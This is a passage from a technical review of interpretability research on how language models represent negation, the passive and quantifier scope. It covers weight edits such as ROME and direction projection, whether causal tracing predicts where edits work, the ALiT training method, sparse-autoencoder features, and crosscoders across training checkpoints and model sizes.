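Here oₕ is the output of head h, and Wₕ is the part of the layer's output matrix that turns oₕ into a residual-stream vector. Setting Wₕ to zero is the same as zero-ablating the head at every position of every text. Adding the head's average contribution back as a constant turns this into mean ablation. No weight edit is equivalent to a counterfactual patch, because the inserted value depends on the second prompt.

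Many components can write along a feature's direction, so removing the direction means editing all the matrices that write to the residual stream. If d is the feature's decoder vector scaled to length 1, each matrix W becomes

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

This removes the component along d from every column of W. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and W has the columns (5, 0) and (1, 2). Their components along d are 3 and 2.2, so the new columns are (5, 0) − 3d = (3.2, −2.4) and (1, 2) − 2.2d = (−0.32, 0.24). Both are at right angles to d, so the edited matrix's output has no component along d for any input.

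A rank-one update gives one particular input a new output. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for rewriting facts, does this to the output matrix of an MLP layer. The key k is the layer's activation for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value v is an output that leads the model to place it in Rome. The update is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)bᵀ, where b · k = 1

For the key, this gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For any other activation x, the output changes by (b · x)(v − Wk), so an activation with b · x = 0.1 gets a tenth of the change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that ROME uses b = Σ⁻¹k / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k), which minimises this unwanted change over ordinary inputs. Here Σ describes how the activations usually vary together.

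ROME suits facts because a fact's subject can serve as the key, but negation has no such subject. Editing the weights so that the activation at "not" produces the usual output for "now" would mostly test whether the model needs to detect "not".

### When a projection equals an ablation

Projecting d out of the weights gives exactly the same result as removing the component along d from the residual stream after every layer's contribution, at every position. This holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream:

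- Embeddings: the starting vector of each token may already contain d. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, which needs the same projection.
- Biases: a constant b added to a layer's output must become b − (d · b)d, or the same amount of d remains at every position.

Normalisation in Gemma 3 complicates the edit further. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* notes that the model normalises attention and MLP outputs, with a learned factor for each dimension, before adding them to the stream. If these factors are 1 and 2, the edited column (3.2, −2.4) becomes (3.2, −4.8), which has a component of −1.92 along d. The researcher would have to multiply d by the factors to get (0.6, 1.6), scale this to length 1, and project it out instead of d.

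Projecting out d completely does more than set a sparse feature to zero, because it also removes what other features contribute along d. If another feature has activation 8 and its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to d, the projection removes 4 units of that feature's contribution.

### Tracing did not predict where editing works

If patching finds where a model stores something, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores clean activations a few layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability towards 1.

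At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the tracing effect correlated with edit success at −0.13. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the largest gains came when the edit had to produce the true answer from a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

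Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact even though only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information is during a run, but that may not be the best place to change it, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains this in more detail. Suppose an early component writes along a direction that a late component reads. Any MLP layer between them can also write along that direction, so editing that layer can change the model's answer even if the layer normally plays no part in producing it.

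An MLP's internal activation has more dimensions than its output, so some directions in it have no effect on the output. The activation can still vary along these directions with the subject, and a rank-one edit can connect them to the output. In layers 20–35 of GPT2-XL, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found that ROME edits closely resembled an intervention on a single direction of this kind. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that normally has no effect, the success score fell below 0.001. Distributed alignment search can find misleading directions in the same way, so the researchers recommend using it on the residual stream, as Yoon and colleagues did for negation.

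Wang and Veitch found that the problem can also affect attention heads. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 heads. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads worked much better than adding one at random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, editing random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective as fine-tuning the output weights of all the heads. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

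This objection applies mainly to edits trained to produce a behaviour, because training can create a new route to the desired output. Deleting a head or a direction involves no training, so it can't create one, but it can still cause general damage, and backup components can hide its effect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between damaging a model to find a capability and editing it to remove knowledge reliably.

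### Better locations can make edits more robust

Checking whether an edit changes the answer may be too easy a test. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared parts picked out by causal tracing with MLP layers that look up the fact. They identified these layers with probes for the sports facts and with path patching for a more general set of facts.

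On multiple-choice versions of the questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited with the other methods. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits based on tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. They argue that tracing favours components that turn stored information into an answer, so editing those components leaves the information itself in place.

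This is good evidence that the right kind of localisation can help, but how much it helped depended on the task. For instance, most locations worked about equally well when the edit changed the sport of every basketball player.

Newer results are mixed too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing results and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. The high figure is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts at the same layer. Average tracing results and editing success can correlate across layers even if tracing can't predict the best layer for a particular fact.

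### Training a model to handle negation

The closest case for negation is a training method from Yoon and colleagues, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It follows from their diagnosis that "not" lowers the original answer's score by too little when the model is confident in that answer. ALiT exaggerates the change that negation already causes:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

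For each question, β is the smallest value of at least 1 that puts another token ahead of the original answer by the gap between the top two tokens on the question without "not". Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. The required gap is 4. Negation changes the scores by −2 and +1, and β multiplies these changes, so (6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, which gives β = 2.67. The target scores are then 4.67 for "Madrid" and 8.67 for "Paris". Yoon and colleagues cap β at 20 and add a loss term that discourages changes to answers to questions without negation.

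They trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on five other benchmarks. The table compares ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative answer, unlikelihood training lowers the original answer's probability, and DPO trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original. Answer variety is the share of answers in each category that differ from the most common one.

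| | Changed answer, PopQA | Changed answer, other benchmarks | Right type of answer, others | Answer variety, others | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

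ALiT had the best overall balance. It reduced repeated answers from 41.9% to 3.5% on PopQA and from 53.1% to 15.0% on the other benchmarks, while average general ability across four benchmarks fell by only 0.4 points. Unlikelihood training reduced general ability even less, but over 40% of the answers it changed outside PopQA were of the wrong type.

Yoon and colleagues also report a breakdown that is hard to reconcile with the table. They split the questions by whether the original answer was the model's usual answer to negated questions. After ALiT, the model changed its answer in 40.2% of cases when the original was its usual answer and 67.1% when it was not. An overall rate should lie between these two, but the table gives overall rates of 85% and 96.6%. The breakdown may weight the questions differently.

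Yoon and colleagues trained small additions to all the attention and MLP matrices, using a loss that depends only on the model's outputs, so the improvement doesn't show that ALiT changed the heads and neurons they had located. The improvement is also weak evidence for the diagnosis, because they didn't compare ALiT with a version that used the same margin for every question.

Researchers could test whether the located components matter by restoring those components' original weights in the trained model. If the model starts repeating answers again, its improvement depends on changes to those components. Copying only the components' trained weights into the original model would test whether these changes are sufficient. Both tests need randomly chosen components of the same size as a control, as Wang and Veitch's results show.

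### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Weights can also help identify a feature's function without an edit. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare the feature's vectors with the model's own matrices in four ways:

- The encoder vector and the token embeddings show which input tokens tend to switch the feature on.
- The decoder vector and the output matrix show which next tokens it promotes.
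- The decoder vector and the next layer's query matrices show how it changes what a position attends to.
- The decoder vector and the next layer's key matrices show how it changes the attention a position receives.

They checked these predictions by setting each feature to zero on the text that activated it most. Removing a feature linked to an output token usually changed that token's logit by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features of similar size. For features with a predicted role in attention, the typical effect was at least nine times that of the controls.

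In Llama-3.1-8B, features recognisable from their input tokens are mostly in the early layers, and those recognisable from their output tokens are mostly in the late layers. A middle-layer feature that tracks negation might therefore not clearly match any token, and its role in attention could be more informative.

The token lists can also identify a feature's topic without showing its polarity. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". Liu and Deng also count a feature as meaningful only if its top tokens are spelled alike, so a negation feature that promotes "not", "never" and "nobody" could fail their test.

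### An edit for one negation feature

None of these studies edits located components to change how a model handles negation, the passive or quantifier scope. For the passive and scope, it makes sense to first find a direction that passes the patching tests. For negation, the three features that Nguyen and colleagues used to control translations are already good candidates.

The layer 13 feature in Llama-3.1-8B is the easiest to test, because the model has no bias terms in the relevant matrices and lacks Gemma 3's extra normalisation. The edit would project the feature's decoder direction out of the token embeddings and every attention and MLP output matrix up to the point where the SAE reads the residual stream, leaving later layers unchanged.

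The model would then translate sentences like these:

| Sentence | Expected translation | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is not asleep. | becomes affirmative | the intended effect |
| The cat is now asleep. | unchanged | general damage |
| The cat is awake. | unchanged | similar meaning without negation |
| The cat is not only asleep but also snoring. | unchanged | "not" without a denial |
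| The teacher wrote "not" on the board. | still contains the word | loss of the word itself |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | unchanged | damage to another operation |

Testing "The cat never slept" would show whether the direction also carries other forms of negation. The researcher should record both the model's translation and the probability it assigns to the correct one, and check that predictions on ordinary text barely change. The control would use random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along this one.

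Setting the feature to zero in the activations is a useful comparison. If the projection removes negation but zeroing the feature does not, other features probably supply much of what the model uses along that direction. If neither works, the researcher can project out several negation features at once using W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the features' decoder vectors. Each added direction makes side effects more likely, so the random control must remove the same number of directions.

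## When do these features appear as models grow and train?

Nearly all the causal evidence on negation comes from fully trained models, most of them with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Comparing models of different sizes, or checkpoints (copies of one model saved during training), could show when a representation of negation forms and what the model relies on before then. But a claim such as "negation emerges at 4 billion parameters" can mean three different things:

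- The behaviour improves: the larger model handles negated questions correctly more often.
- A feature exists: the larger model has a negation feature and the smaller one doesn't.
- A circuit does or doesn't recur: components with the same roles and connections do the work in both models, or only in one.

A model can improve without forming a new feature, by making better use of one it already had. Two models can also give the same answers through different internal computations.

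### Why an absent feature may not be absent

Feature 5,000 in one SAE doesn't correspond to feature 5,000 in another, because the numbering depends on the random values that training starts from. Decoder vectors can't be compared directly across model sizes either, because they have 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two checkpoints of one model have decoder vectors with the same number of dimensions, but training can move the same information to a new direction.

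Delisle and Tan trained SAEs twice on the same activations and found that many features from one run had no counterpart in the other. If a third of the features at one checkpoint have no match at the next, variation between SAE training runs alone could explain it. A count of new features should therefore be compared with the share of unmatched features between two SAEs for the same checkpoint.

Differences in SAE settings can also be mistaken for effects of model size. A LessWrong post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compared GPT-2 small with Gemma-2-9B, using published SAEs for each. A given text activated about 1% of GPT-2's features but 7–38% of Gemma's. The post interprets this as a denser representation in the larger model. But two SAEs for the same model can also differ widely. If both have 16,000 features, and one allows 10 active features per token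 while the other allows 100, a 20-token text can activate up to 1.25% of the first SAE's features and 12.5% of the second's. To show that a negation feature emerges with size, researchers would have to find it in several SAEs for the larger model and fail to find it in equally good ones for the smaller model.

### Three ways to match features

The simplest way to match features is to run the same text through both models and correlate the activations. Two features match if they are active on the same tokens and by similar amounts. This is easiest when the models split text into the same tokens, as models from one family often do. But "not" accounts for so much of the negation in ordinary text that a detector for the word could correlate well with a feature for negated clauses. Sentences like "The lawyer who was not late was often kind" would distinguish the two.

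Researchers can also match features by their causal effect. They remove or add one feature in each model and check whether the outputs change in the same way on the same prompts. This can give a different result from matching features by when they are active. Nguyen and colleagues used a single feature in Gemma and another in Llama to control negation in translations. The two features had similar effects, but Gemma's was mostly active at "not" and Llama's was often active at the full stop.

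A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on several models or checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write it as

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

Here x_c is the activation of checkpoint c at a token, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has a single activation value but a separate decoder vector for every checkpoint. The sparsity penalty multiplies the activation by the lengths of these vectors, so a feature that only helps to rebuild the later checkpoint gets a very short vector for the earlier one. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm summarises this:

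RelDec = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

Lengths of 0.2 and 1.8 give 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the second checkpoint. But a long decoder vector doesn't show that the feature matters for any particular task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore replace the lengths with causal effects, in a measure they call the relative indirect effect (RelIE). The effect E_c is how far setting the feature to zero moves checkpoint c's preference towards the wrong answer, and the share of checkpoint c is

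RelIE_c = |E_c| / Σ |E|

where the sum covers all the checkpoints. They estimate the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature.

Two properties of this measure would matter for negation. It ignores signs, so a feature that helps by 0.5 early in training and harms by 0.5 later gets equal shares, as if its effect had not changed. The encoder also sums the activations of all the checkpoints, so the later checkpoint can activate a feature that then helps reconstruct the earlier checkpoint's activations. A "shared" feature may therefore include information that the earlier checkpoint had not yet computed. Patching each checkpoint separately would test for this.

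### Agreement features over training

Bayazit and colleagues applied crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They studied subject–verb agreement, not negation, the passive or scope. Pythia's accuracy on the BLiMP agreement pairs rose from near 50% after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion. The table shows how the causal effect of some features divides among three checkpoints.

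| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ists" as part of a word | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models start with features that detect particular tokens and move towards features for grammatical categories. The examples fit this, but people labelled each checkpoint's ten strongest features by reading the texts that most activate them, and early features are harder to label. The feature for "man" also shows why changes in a single feature need cautious interpretation. Pythia presumably didn't lose the ability to recognise the word at 4 billion tokens and then relearn it, so another feature may have detected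 the word in between.

Features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. The last two checkpoints shared most of the important features, but each also had some of its own. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't mean that the mechanism has stopped changing. If negation develops like agreement, a detector for "not" should appear first and a representation of clause polarity later, possibly without a jump in accuracy.

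The multilingual model BLOOM shows a similar pattern in how languages share features. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English, while the features common to several languages mostly detected punctuation. Languages shared clearly more of their ten most important features for number agreement at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Most of Hindi's overlap with the other languages still came from punctuation and brackets. The negation features that work in eight languages were found in fully trained models, so they may also have started as separate features, but nobody seems to have checked.

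### Negation in three sizes of Gemma 3

The Gemma 3 family offers the best comparison of negation across model sizes. Nguyen and colleagues steered translations using the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* measured how often a model changes a correct answer when the question is negated. The steering figures are for English.

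| Model | Negation added by steering | Negation removed by steering | Answer changed under negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 86.9% | 77.0% | not tested |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.0% | 88.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.0% | 95.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | not tested | not tested | 62.6% |

The steering results show that even the smallest of these models has a direction that controls negation. Nguyen and colleagues tested SAE features only in the 4B model, so their results don't establish when a sparse feature appears. With about 100 test sentences, the difference between 98% and 99% is one sentence, but the change from 1B to 4B is larger. The trend with size is less consistent in French, where adding negation worked in 82%, 92% and 84% of cases as the models got larger.

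The rise in changed answers is also uneven. On PhantomWiki, a logical reasoning benchmark, the rate fell from 66.4% at 4B to 50.4% at 12B, then rose to 70.1% at 27B. Between 12B and 27B, the rate rose by an average of about 24 percentage points on the two benchmarks with images and about 11 on the four text benchmarks. The models are also tested on different questions, because each model's rate counts only the questions it first answered correctly. The 4B model got 32.6% of the original questions right and the 27B model 44.8%. It would be fairer to compare the models only on questions that all three answer correctly.

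### Easy to steer but still unreliable

Steering adds negation to 98% of Gemma 3 4B's translations, yet the model changes its answer to only 39% of negated questions. Suppose "Madrid" scores g higher than the best alternative on the original question, and negating the question shifts the scores by s towards the alternative. The model changes its answer only if s is greater than g. Steering replaces the usual negation signal with one two to six times as strong, so it can succeed even when the usual signal is too weak. Negation also has less to overcome in translation, because the model has memorised that Madrid is the capital of Spain but has memorised nothing that favours an affirmative version of "We will finish the chapter tonight".

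This can also hide progress. A larger model usually encodes more facts and may predict them with higher confidence, which raises g. Models also repeat their answers more often when their confidence is high. If g and s both grow by 3, the negation signal has become stronger but the answer stays the same. Since larger Gemma models change more answers overall, s has probably grown faster than g on most of these benchmarks.

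Steering success is a poor measure of growth once it approaches 100%. The lowest steering strength that reverses half of the translations would be more informative, because it could keep falling as models improve. Researchers would need to express it as a multiple of the direction's natural length in each model.

### Why accuracy on negation falls early in training

The same two quantities help explain how OLMo 2's accuracy on prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" changed during training. Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints of the model and found that accuracy fell sharply early on, then rose again and stabilised. The finished model gets 54.0% of these prompts right.

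An untrained model should get about half of negated prompts right because it has no learned preference between "frog" and "dog". Suppose it first learns to associate amphibians with frogs, which favours "frog" by 3, while "not" shifts the scores only 1 towards "dog". It will now get nearly every negated prompt wrong, although it has learned more. When "not" later shifts the scores by around 3, the two effects roughly cancel and accuracy returns to about half. The model is then about as accurate as it was before training, but for a different reason.

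Zhou and colleagues report that OLMo 2 was sensitive to negation from an early stage, meaning that "not" shifted the logit difference in the right direction. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model began processing negation later than it did.

They suggest that accuracy falls early because the shortcut attention that favours "frog" is forming. That is plausible, but they measured only accuracy and sensitivity at these checkpoints, and the curve would look the same if MLP layers were responsible. Cutting off late attention at each checkpoint, as they did in the finished models, would test this directly. If the shortcut causes the fall, accuracy at the lowest point should recover.

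### Does the same circuit recur at different sizes?

Yoon and colleagues come closest to comparing negation circuits across model sizes. They found a shared direction at the end of the prompt, and subtracting it had a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Both models therefore have a similar signal, but this doesn't show that the same kinds of heads produce it.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study of numbers, comes closer to a full comparison. It tested six models on prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and all six were at least 98% accurate. It then swapped the two numbers and patched one attention head at a time. For each model, the table gives the two largest recoveries, the depth of the strongest head as a share of the model's layers, and the strongest connection between two heads in the path patching results.

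| Model | Strongest head | Depth | Recovery | Next head | Strongest connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | L17H1 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | L24H5 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | L22H5 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L18H15 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | L15H4 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | L25H8 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 | not tested |

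Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit that Llama and Gemma lack. In each Qwen model, a head about two-thirds of the way through the layers appears to write the answer into the residual stream. In Llama and Gemma, "yes" and "no" prompts are already separable before the strongest head, so that head seems to pass on an existing signal.

The contrast between families is weaker than it sounds. Bhardia and colleagues checked for separation only along the two directions in which the activations vary most, so the answer could be present in Qwen too, along a direction in which they vary less. Llama's strongest head also has 2.6 times the effect of its next strongest, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models, although Bhardia and colleagues say that no head stands out sharply in Llama or Gemma. Their description is correct for Gemma.

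The similarity within the Qwen family also has limits. Connections between heads are much weaker in the 4B and 7B models than in the two smaller ones, and the path patching results for Qwen3-4B list L22H6 instead of L22H5, the head identified by the earlier patching. The two larger models have 32 and 28 heads per layer, compared with 16 in the others, so the computation may be spread over more heads. The same type of head recurs at a similar depth across sizes, but there is good evidence that the same chain of heads recurs only for the two smallest models.

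### The passive and scope

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, followed ten types of sentence transformation, including passives, through checkpoints of Pythia-410M. They averaged the last layer's vectors over all the tokens in a sentence and measured the distance between the two versions:

d = ‖h̄(transformed) − h̄(original)‖

The average distance increased during training and rose sharply around step 64,000 of Pythia's 143,000, after roughly 128 billion tokens. Agreement accuracy in the larger Pythia-1B had passed 90% by step 2,000, or 4 billion tokens. Either transformations such as the passive develop far later than agreement, or the distance measures something other than their development.

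The second explanation seems more likely. If every vector in the model doubles in length, the distance doubles too, and Chen and colleagues don't describe a correction for this. Dividing the distance by the average distance between unrelated sentences would help. Chen and colleagues also found that the difference vectors for the ten types had separated into clusters by steps 16,000–64,000, which longer vectors alone can't explain. But passives add "was" and often "by", so their difference vectors could form a cluster even if the model doesn't represent voice.

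Their only causal test used a fully trained model with 32 layers. They set the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers to zero one at a time, and attributed 65% of the total effect on the transformed sentences to MLP layers. This figure combines several transformations, so it doesn't identify a component for the passive, and testing only a fully trained model can't show when one forms.

The evidence on model size and quantifier scope is behavioural. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, seeing the ambiguous sentence helped Llama 2 choose the preferred reading at 70 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. Researchers would have to find a scope feature in a model that handles scope well before they could follow one through training.

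### Models that would allow the comparison

Pythia is the best series for separating the effects of model size and training time. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), a study of how models rate improbable and impossible events, used ten Pythia sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 20 checkpoints each from step 0 to step 143,000. Running the same negation, passive and scope prompts on these 200 checkpoints would show when each behaviour changes. Researchers could then apply crosscoders and patching to the checkpoints around those changes, plus a few from periods when accuracy is flat. This is feasible because Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder for three checkpoints of a 1B model takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

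OLMo and BLOOM also have public checkpoints, and OLMo was trained for longer while BLOOM covers more languages. For studying the effect of size alone, Gemma 3 is more convenient because Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for its different sizes. Someone could repeat the search for a single negation feature at 1B and 12B without training anything.

Public checkpoints can't show which part of the training data produced a feature, because researchers can't change the data those models were trained on. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 small from scratch on altered versions of English, with five random starting points for each. In one version, the marker for a singular or plural verb comes four words after the verb. They repeated their causal tests at several checkpoints. Researchers could study the passive in the same way by training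 one model on ordinary text and another on text without any passives that contain "by". They could then test whether the second model still forms a feature for the passive clause and whether that feature is active when the model first sees a passive with "by".
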